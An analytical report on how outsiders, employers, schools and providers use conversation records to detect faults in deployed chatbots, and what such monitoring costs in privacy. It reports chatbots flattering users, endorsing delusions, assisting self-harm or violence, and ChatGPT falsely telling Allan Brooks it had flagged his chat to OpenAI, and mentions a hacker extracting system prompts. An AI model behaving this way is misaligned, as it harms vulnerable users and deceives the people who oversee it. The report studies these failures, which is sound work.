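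A small test by the evaluation group METR gives some idea of what models can reliably judge from transcripts. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read records of coding sessions and estimated how long the tasks would have taken a person. On 34 samples, its estimates correlated with human estimates at 0.83. But METR did not separately check whether the model could tell which parts of a task had succeeded, which matters more for finding faults.

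An employer could check a smart report, Claude's account of its own work, against the original transcripts, which are available through the compliance service. Hiding names in the report protects employees but makes this check harder, because it also hides the session numbers. The employer would then have to match sessions by their dates and summaries. Turning on the option to reveal names makes the numbers available too.

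The privacy rules also limit what the reports can show. An organisation that has set up Claude to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, can't use smart reports at all. In other organisations, a session in which Claude gave bad advice about medication would have no summary. These are sensible limits on what a manager should see, but they exclude conversations in which a wrong answer could do serious harm.

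An employer that wanted independent evidence could take a random sample from its compliance records, remove the names, and ask experienced staff or another company's model to grade the replies. Somebody would still read employees' conversations, but would not need to know whose they were.

### The faults that programmers found in Claude Code

In spring 2026, customers showed that they could use their own logs to detect when an AI product had got worse. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on the software site GitHub that Claude could no longer do complex engineering. Laurenzo's group had searched months of its own logs and dated the decline to February, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Claude itself wrote the attached analysis, arguing that it now often edited code before reading it properly. The security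 company TrustedSec also measured its own results and reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code.

Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. On 23 April it published a detailed explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

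- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug. Once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning at every later step and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep replies short, including a limit of 25 words between uses of a tool. It removed this four days later, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

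Anthropic's own tests and its staff's daily use did not initially reproduce these problems. The company said it could find and fix them because users sent feedback or posted specific examples. This is strong evidence that people outside the provider can find faults it has missed, and that the provider may correct them. However, the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change, a technology executive told LeadDev.

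The part that log analysis played is less clear. Anthropic thanked users in general and did not mention AMD. Laurenzo's group also dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had stopped showing Claude's reasoning by default in February, so it was missing from the transcripts on users' machines. The analysis had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for absent reasoning. The report's author insisted that Anthropic had cut the reasoning itself. No one outside Anthropic could settle the question from the logs alone.

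An employer that relied on Anthropic's compliance records would have had the same difficulty. Two of the faults affected Claude's reasoning, which those records omit, and the third was in the hidden instructions. The employer could have seen that Claude was repeating itself and forgetting what it had done, but not what caused it.

Old logs were essential, but according to the report, Claude Code deletes local transcripts after a few weeks by default, so most users had nothing from January to compare with April. A ChatGPT customer that relies on OpenAI's 30 days of logs would have the same problem. Longer storage makes it easier to notice that a model has changed, but it also leaves more of employees' conversations for somebody to search or steal. That tradeoff is fairly easy to accept for coding sessions, because most of the text is about code. It would be harder to accept for a general chatbot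 that employees also tell about their health or their boss.

Laurenzo's group used its own logs to judge the tool it worked with. There seems to be no published case of an employer finding a fault in a model by searching its staff's compliance records and then reporting it to the provider. Some may have done so privately, since a customer with a large contract can complain to its account manager. But companies buy these tools to catch leaks and will mostly find leaks with them, which fits the shortage of public cases.

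### Work that employers can't see

Compliance records cover only the accounts the employer runs. HR Tech Edge's *Survey* reports that, among more than 1,000 American desk workers with degrees, 60% relied on free AI services instead of tools from their employer. Among full-time desk workers who used AI, 22% said their employer actively monitored how they used it. Only 36% said their employer had a formal AI policy, and 28% said they would keep using AI if their employer banned it.

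EisnerAmper, an accounting and advisory firm, published the survey as its own research. It sells employers advice on technology and pay, so it benefits if they think they are falling behind. The 22% also reflects what employees believe. Some employees may not know that their employer collects their prompts, so the true share may be higher.

In a post promoting Purview, Microsoft similarly claims that over half of corporate users bring their own AI tools to work. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because the post is promotional and attributes it only to "recent trends of 2025". Still, both estimates suggest that an employer reading only its official accounts would miss much of what its staff ask AI models.

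Employers can close some of the gap by installing software on work computers or decrypting the traffic. But if Purview only warns an employee who pastes a client's details into a personal ChatGPT account, the employer learns about the paste but not the advice ChatGPT gave.

Employees see every reply the AI gives them. In the EisnerAmper survey, 68% of those who used AI said they had caught it making mistakes. An employer could ask staff to report those mistakes, with the relevant part of the chat attached, and learn a good deal about the model without searching anyone's records. Anthropic got much of its evidence about Claude Code this way, through a feedback command that users chose to run. Employees can't report errors they don't notice, so someone would still have to read a sample of transcripts to find those.

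### Gaggle and the monitoring of pupils

Schools have more experience than employers with automated alerts about what people write. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans pupils' writing and images for signs of danger, such as self-harm or violence. About 1,500 school districts use it, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that opposes this kind of monitoring.

An Associated Press investigation, published in Fortune (2025), found that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Even if all the others were real cases, Gaggle's precision was a little over a third, and nobody has published its recall, the share of real cases it caught.

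Schools have summoned students over false alarms. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photographs by students in a photography class as nudity, and the school called the students in to explain. They all said their pictures contained no nudity. In Vancouver, Washington, a girl had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Monitoring software raised alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024, according to an AP story that Value the Markets reprinted as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. The AP doesn't explain the difference, but pupils who write stories and make art for their classes probably produce more work that triggers false alerts.

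The alerts also revealed private information about pupils. Records from Vancouver suggested that at least six pupils may have been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria, Newsday reported from the AP's investigation. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate said a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to their family. Some parents did not know the software existed.

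School officials in Vancouver defended even the false alarms. One counsellor said an alert was a chance to meet a pupil she might not have met otherwise. This is a benefit, though a school could arrange such meetings without reading anyone's files. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the EFF points out that the company designed the measure itself. Without a comparison with similar schools that don't use the software, nobody can tell how many of those pupils would have been safe anyway.

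Students in Lawrence have sued the school district in federal court, alleging that it searches everything students write without suspecting anyone in particular, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The district's leaders declined to comment.

O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, used purchasing databases to identify 14 such companies, including Gaggle, and compared the claims on their websites. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, ten said they used AI to flag activity, and only six said a human team then reviewed the results. Pupils whose only computer belongs to the school are monitored the most, because they use it for their private lives as well as their homework.

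There are no comparable published figures for alerts about pupils' conversations with AI. The false alarms seen in Lawrence would probably occur there too, because pupils bring a lot of homework to chatbots, and an essay about a war or a question about *Macbeth* could trigger an alert. Scanning the model's replies for the same words could cause more false alarms, since even a careful answer about suicide has to use the word.

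A university with ChatGPT Edu could use its compliance records to examine the chatbot instead of the students. Lecturers could grade a few hundred anonymized chatbot answers in their own subjects, and the university would learn more about the model from those grades than from years of alerts about students.

### What the law allows employers to read

The leading European case concerns an older form of chat, instant messaging. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In 2007 the company recorded his messages for several days, found intimate ones to his brother and fiancée, and fired him for using its systems for private purposes.

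In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. The judgment doesn't forbid employers to monitor messages. It requires national courts to consider several questions:

- Did the employer tell the employee in advance that it might monitor messages, and how?
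- How much did it read, for how long, and who saw the results?
- Did it have a legitimate reason, and a stronger one for reading the content than for recording that messages were sent?
- Could it have achieved the same aim less intrusively?
- What happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards were there?

The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned Bărbulescu that it might read the content of his messages. By the same reasoning, a vague line in a staff handbook about monitoring IT systems may not justify reading an employee's chats with an AI model. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain also requires employers to have a lawful basis for collecting such records and to tell staff about the collection.

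Employers can justify checks on the model more easily than checks on staff when they have to consider less intrusive means. They can find out whether a chatbot gives wrong answers by reading a sample of conversations with the names removed, but they eventually need a name if they are looking for the person who leaked a client list.

American law gives employers more freedom. Federal law restricts the interception of electronic communications, but it makes exceptions for consent and for some access by the service provider, and employers commonly obtain consent through their policies. A few states, including New York, Connecticut and Delaware, require notice. New York makes private employers tell new staff in writing that they may monitor email and internet use, and get an acknowledgement. These rules mainly ensure that employees know about the monitoring, and do little to limit how much an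 employer reads.

Illingworth wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (September 2026) that no employer had yet been shown to discipline someone for what they typed into an enterprise AI tool. The nearest British example involves ordinary workplace messages. After one report of misuse at a BT call centre in Dundee, the company went through three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two people. Their managers had already read the messages by the time the two won unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553.

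In a consultation on workplace monitoring that closed on 30 September 2026, the British government asked whether the rules should be stricter. The options were a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing monitoring technology, and non-binding guidance.

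## What conversation records have shown outsiders about model behaviour

People outside AI companies have found faults in deployed models by reading real conversations. Most were researchers who had run a trial, users who donated their chat logs after a crisis, lawyers for a bereaved family, or people who posted screenshots because ChatGPT had praised a terrible idea. Few were parents, employers or schools.

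### A career coach that almost never disagreed

The most thorough of these checks concerns a chatbot that university researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help young adults think about their careers. In a 2025 randomised trial, some participants talked to the chatbot over four days, while others answered nearly the same questions in a plain online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot's users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them.

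In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) analysed all 17,930 turns of 185 people's conversations with a chatbot. They also had the chatbot's hidden instructions, so they could compare what it wrote with what it was supposed to do. They were independent of OpenAI, but several of them had run the chatbot's trial, so they were checking a chatbot from their own project.

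They worked in four steps:

1. Two people independently coded 100 of the chatbot's turns and 100 of the participants'. For the chatbot, they marked nine kinds of action, including praise, advice, asking for a decision, and "challenge", which meant raising a doubt that the participant had not raised.
2. The researchers tested four language models on the turns where the two people had agreed, and chose two that matched the human coding closely enough.
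3. Those two models coded all the conversations.
4. The researchers compared the results with the instructions, and with surveys that the participants had filled in.

| Instruction | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of turns |
| Finish each session with the scripted ending | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Ask only one question at a time (smaller study) | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns |
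| Do not be overly agreeable | Praised or reassured the participant in 52% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the participant in 1.2% of turns |

The chatbot followed some of the rules that could be checked by counting, but broke the rules about its manner. The praise figure includes brief openers such as "Great", but even without them the chatbot praised participants in about a third of its turns. The instruction to challenge people seems to have had no effect. The rate of challenge was 1.1% in the smaller study, whose instructions never mentioned it. The human coders agreed less about what counted as challenge than about anything else, but they agreed it was rare.

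A participant could hardly have noticed this fault. In the larger study, 55% of participants were never challenged in any session, and the chatbot would just have seemed friendly to them. Someone can detect the fault only by knowing the instructions and counting challenges across many conversations.

The audit also shows that breaking an instruction is different from harming a user. Nepal and colleagues found no link between the amount of praise and any outcome. Getting participants to decide, which the instructions had asked for, was linked to a worse outcome. When someone hesitated, the chatbot usually asked again, and the people it asked most often ended the study with the most doubt, even after adjusting for their doubt at the start. This was the only clear result from 32 such tests, and it rests on 107 people. Indecisive people also gave the chatbot more reasons to ask again, so their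 indecision may explain both the repeated questions and the doubt.

### Logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected conversations from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The final sample had 19 people and 391,562 messages, many of them exchanged with GPT-4o.

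The researchers wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and used a Google model to apply them to every message. The model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or the conversation had some grand significance, and 21.2% as presenting the chatbot as sentient.

Two researchers then read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). They did not read the unflagged messages in the same way, so they could not say how many cases the model had missed.

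After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. After the 82 violent messages, they discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures, a third and 17%, for how often they encouraged it. In one case, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards.

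These logs are strong evidence that deployed chatbots have made such replies. Readers can't infer from them how common the replies are, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The study also had no comparison group. Chatbots may tell many contented users that their ideas are historic, and if so, the flattery alone would not explain why these 19 people came to harm.

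*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 first- and second-hand reports, 102 of which describe delusions. The reports don't include transcripts, so readers can't check what the chatbot wrote.

Researchers can also use transcripts to study whether the user or the chatbot was leading. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people, drawn from the same collection. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the conversations much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it did not.

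A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect came from the chatbot's own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. If this is right, a chatbot that has once agreed that a user is a prophet will tend to keep agreeing, even after the user drops the subject.

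The order of messages can't prove what caused what. A user whose illness is getting worse may write stranger messages and draw stranger replies, regardless of the chatbot's influence. Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment would establish the cause but would be unethical. The labels were also imperfect, since about a third of the user messages that the software labelled delusional did not seem delusional to most of the human raters.

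A single long transcript can expose a fault to a reader who knows the system well, though confirming it may require the company's help. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours in a conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a formula on which the fate of the world depended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all of it, more than a million words, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. After Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Adler knew that ChatGPT had no such ability when he worked there, but he found the claim so convincing that he asked the company, which confirmed that it was false.

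Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had published. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement", according to Futurism. Brooks had already sent OpenAI's support team excerpts and descriptions of the harm to him. The team's replies were mostly generic, and some offered advice on personalisation settings. He had evidence of a serious fault but no effective way to get it corrected. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

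### The conversations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, described in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*, details months of his conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have read those conversations while he was alive.

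The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide, helped him write a note and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. He first used it for homework, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). By the complaint's count, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. PPC Land reports a further allegation that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or directed him to a person.

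OpenAI gave a different account of the same records in its answer to the court that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

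These are the claims of two opposing parties, not a court's findings. Their numbers don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous advice in other replies. The count of 1,275 mentions of suicide is hard to interpret by itself, since a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. A neutral reader would need the whole transcript to judge how ChatGPT behaved, and even that couldn't show whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

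The alleged flags matter more for oversight. If the figures are right, even a very strict threshold would have given a reviewer 23 messages to read over about seven months. The failure would then have come after detection. Adler similarly said of Brooks's case that OpenAI had tools that could have caught the flattery but had not connected them to anything that would act on it.

### How users exposed the flattery of GPT-4o

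In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Users soon posted many examples on X and Reddit. In examples that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and told someone who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. According to Fortune (2025), Adler pointed out that this behaviour contradicted OpenAI's published rules against sycophancy.

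OpenAI acted within days. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives this sequence:

- **24 and 25 April:** It released the update to users in stages.
- **27 April:** By that Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery.
- **28 April:** It began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

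Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company now thinks several training changes combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

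According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, before the public complained. Managers approved it because users in the trial came back more often. OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how much the public posts contributed. The posts did make the fault hard to ignore, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a fix.

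OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and announce even subtle updates. The episode is probably the clearest case of ordinary users helping to correct a model. The correction took much less time than the seven weeks that Claude Code users waited for an explanation in 2026.

Shared screenshots exposed the fault quickly because it was common and easy to recognise. Each one was weak evidence, since people share the most ridiculous replies and a reader can't see the earlier messages or any custom instructions. But many people saw the same change in the same few days, and they remembered how ChatGPT had answered the week before.

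Subtler flattery got much less attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that company leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. In April, an outcry led OpenAI to withdraw an absurdly flattering version and restore the March one, which The Decoder says had its own problems with sycophancy.

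### What a provider can see in 1.5 million conversations

Screenshots and donated logs show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs. A provider can estimate the frequency from its own traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

Researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements to the chatbot, or act against their own values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a chatbot poses a severe risk to a user's grasp of reality if it confirms their belief that the government is plotting against them.

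| What the models found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | 5,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's guidance against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

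In the large sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the riskier ones got more approval than average. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, because training a model on users' approval may teach it to flatter them.

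Donated logs let Moore and colleagues follow one person's decline over weeks. Sharma and colleagues could not do this because, for privacy reasons, they examined each conversation separately.

The rates are also less certain than they look. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreement even if the human chose "moderate". If the system wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points.

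Outsiders can't rerun this study's analysis, just as they can't rerun OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that AI companies are more likely to publish findings that make them look good. This study is a partial exception, since it reports that the problem seemed to grow over the previous year and that users rated the risky conversations highly.

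### How many conversations a monitor needs

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that a single conversation is free of it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rare fault, this is very close to e^(−*np*). For a monitor to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none must fall to 5%. This happens when *np* is about 3, so the monitor needs about 3/*p* conversations.

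The table applies this to a family with 2,000 conversations a year and an employer with 5 million. The second row uses the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of reality.

| How common the fault is | Conversations needed for a 95% chance | Family, in a year | Employer, in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 20 cases | About 50,000 cases |
| 1 in 1,300 | About 3,900 | 78% chance of at least one | About 3,800 cases |
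| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2% chance of at least one | About 50 cases |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.02% chance of at least one | 39% chance of at least one |

If parents read all 2,000 of their family's conversations from a year and find nothing wrong, they can use the same formula to rule out only faults that occur in more than about 1 in 670 conversations.

An employer can expect its records to contain about 50 cases of the 1-in-100,000 fault, but finding them takes a lot of time. If software catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations, it will flag about 40 real cases and 5,000 false alarms. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

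The formula also works only if faults are spread evenly, which is rarely true. If a model goes wrong mainly when people talk about love or religion, an employer's 5 million conversations about contracts and code may contain no faults of this kind. Faults also cluster in particular people's conversations. Brooks's conversation filled 300 hours. A monitor could read a very large number of ordinary chats without finding one like it, then find hundreds of bad replies in a single log.

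A monitor needs still more data to tell whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. Suppose the rate of the fault doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. With 300,000 conversations from each version, the monitor would expect to see three cases from the old version and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5 million from each, it would expect 50 and 100 cases, and chance would almost certainly not explain the difference.

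### Tying a fault to a model

Moore and colleagues could not identify the models used by nine of their 19 participants. Their inventory of harmful replies therefore describes chatbots in general better than any one product.

Even a correct model name may not identify the version. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing its name. During the five days of the flattery episode, "GPT-4o" could mean the old model, the new model with its original hidden instructions, the new model with corrected instructions, or the old model again. A screenshot from that week is hard to interpret without the date and preferably the hour. The Raines also blame GPT-4o in their complaint, but Adam died about two weeks before the flattering update, so that update can't explain ChatGPT's replies to him.

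Hidden instructions may have contributed to the flattery. An OpenAI employee wrote at the time that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to VentureBeat (2025). A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions before and after the change, and he compared the two to look for the cause. OpenAI later blamed mostly training, which comparing the instructions could not have revealed.

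A model's behaviour can also depend on the user's earlier chats. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of those chats can sometimes make sycophancy worse, and the memories don't appear in the text of the current chat. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues kept pasting in a message the chatbot had written, to carry its "personality" from one conversation to the next. Someone who read only the last of those conversations might blame the model for behaviour that the user had built up over many sessions.

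Providers also have trouble telling from conversation records whether a new model caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that riskier conversations became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the increase to those models, because the kinds of people who gave feedback, or how much they trusted Claude, may also have changed. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to run an experiment, such as giving similar users different versions of Claude at the same time.

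Outsiders can run small experiments by sending the same conversation to two versions of a model, or to one version with two sets of instructions, and comparing the replies. Researchers' test accounts work in much the same way. But a company may have withdrawn the version that caused the harm by the time anyone reads the transcript. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within a week of releasing it.

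### What it would take to pool records

Families could in principle find rare faults by combining their records. Finding a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would require 300,000 conversations, or 150 families with 2,000 each. If their provider used five versions of the model during the year, they would need 300,000 conversations with each version, or about 750 families.

Such a pool would be useful only if it met several conditions:

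- **A fair sample.** Families would have to contribute ordinary conversations as well as alarming ones. A pool of alarming ones would be like the donated logs, good for showing what can go wrong and useless for showing how often.
- **A complete record.** Each conversation would need both sides of the exchange, the date and time, the product, the model's name and any custom instructions.
- **Shared definitions.** If one school counts every mention of suicide and another counts only dangerous replies, their totals can't be added together. Moore and colleagues have published their codes and software, which would be a reasonable start, but they recommend the software only for broad statistics or for choosing which messages people should read.
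- **A test of the detector.** Someone would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the software did *not* flag, to estimate how many faults it misses.

The people whose conversations are in the pool would also need protection, which is difficult because the conversations most worth studying are often the most private.

Even a very large pool of conversation records would suit some questions better than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far auditors can make up for limited access to a model by collecting more data or using more computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the access, data and computing power each one had.

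In experiments that measured whether a model treated two groups differently, more data and computing power helped auditors more than access to the model's internals. But some access to internal activity was crucial for detecting lies by language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, and extra data helped only modestly. The auditors could query the models directly, which a pool of old transcripts doesn't allow, and the models in the fairness test were tiny. Still, the results suggest that pooled transcripts would be better for finding out whether a chatbot gives girls and boys different career advice than for catching one that lies convincingly, as ChatGPT did to Brooks.

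## Harms recorded when conversations are watched, kept or sold

Anyone who pools conversations to study a model creates a new collection of private text, as does an employer who downloads compliance logs or a parent who installs monitoring software. Some of the harm comes from access, when somebody reads a conversation or the user fears that somebody will. Some comes from storage, because a thief can steal a copy and a court can demand it. The rest comes from onward sharing, when the holder passes the copy to a company the user has never dealt with. Each needs its own remedy. For example, deleting logs after a month doesn't help an employee whose manager reads them on the first day, and a strict rule about which managers may read them won't stop a thief.

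### Stress at work

The best measurements come from workplaces. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers. Electronic monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. If employers monitored half of all workers, and half of all workers felt stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that 55.5% of monitored workers felt stressed, compared with 44.5% of the others.

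Ravid and colleagues published a second meta-analysis the same year, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. They also found more stress among monitored workers and no evidence of better performance. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive. The two meta-analyses drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

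These effects are small, and they are averages across very different practices, such as counting a call centre's calls, tracking a van and filming a shop floor. Few of the workers were having anything like a private conversation with a chatbot. Reading an employee's chat about a divorce could easily cause more distress than counting her phone calls, but we can't tell from these averages how much more. They do weaken the case for monitoring as a way to raise productivity, since on average it doesn't seem to make people get more work done.

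The distress can be severe. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long. She often needed interpreters for her patients. Duong said she felt almost completely hopeless. She went on medical leave, and says her employer then ended her employment.

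Arianna Anaya, who taught college writing, found that an administrator was using the college's learning software to read her students' essays and her comments on them. The essays covered abuse, eating disorders and family trauma. A colleague printed out the comments and criticised her casual tone. The college later did not renew her contract, and she doesn't know why. Anaya says the experience made her "quite paranoid".

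Both accounts come from the workers, and neither involves an AI model. Anaya's still resembles what could happen with a chatbot's account record, because the administrator who read the teacher's words also read what others had confided to her. A nurse or social worker who asks a chatbot for advice may likewise describe someone who doesn't know the conversation exists.

In both cases the harm came from someone who had permission to read the files, so encrypting them or deleting them sooner would have helped very little. The remedies are limits on who may read the files, for what purpose, and what readers may do with what they find.

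### Questions people stop asking

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because someone may be watching. It is hard to measure because the questions people avoid asking leave no record. The best-known studies rely on a natural experiment that began in June 2013, when newspapers started publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might be watching what they did online.

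Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the NSA's online surveillance was revealed. Views fell by about a fifth or more. But the Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months earlier, so fading interest in the news may explain some of the drop.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. They had people rate search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the American government, or to embarrass them in front of a friend. After the revelations, people searched less for terms that might bring trouble. Outside the United States, they also searched less for terms that were only embarrassing. The second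 result matters more for chatbots, because it suggests that people who feel watched may also become reluctant to raise ordinary private subjects.

An older experiment more closely resembles a conversation with an AI model. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about themselves to a virtual interviewer. They told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person controlled it from another room. Participants who believed no person was controlling it were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

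The experimenters decided what each participant heard, so differences in how talkative people already were can't explain the result. But the interviewer was far more limited than today's chatbots, and an operator listening live is different from a parent who might read the chat later. People may also behave differently when only software scans their words. Still, the experiment makes it likely that some users will say less if they are told a person may read their chats.

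Evidence about chilling effects in offices is mostly opinion. In a 2023 survey quoted on a page from the AI Now Institute, more than 56% of employees felt anxious about being watched and 43% called it a violation of trust. Amba Kak, the institute's executive director, says that monitoring messages has a chilling effect on what people say at work. Her claim is plausible, but these survey results don't show whether employees held anything back.

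Employers want some of this effect. A hospital that warns staff about monitoring hopes they will stop pasting patients' notes into chatbots. But the same warning may deter a nurse from asking about her own depression, or from checking a drug dose she is ashamed not to know. The transcripts would not show this loss, because she would never have asked the questions. The research on snooping suggests that monitored teenagers may also confide less in their parents, not only in the chatbot.

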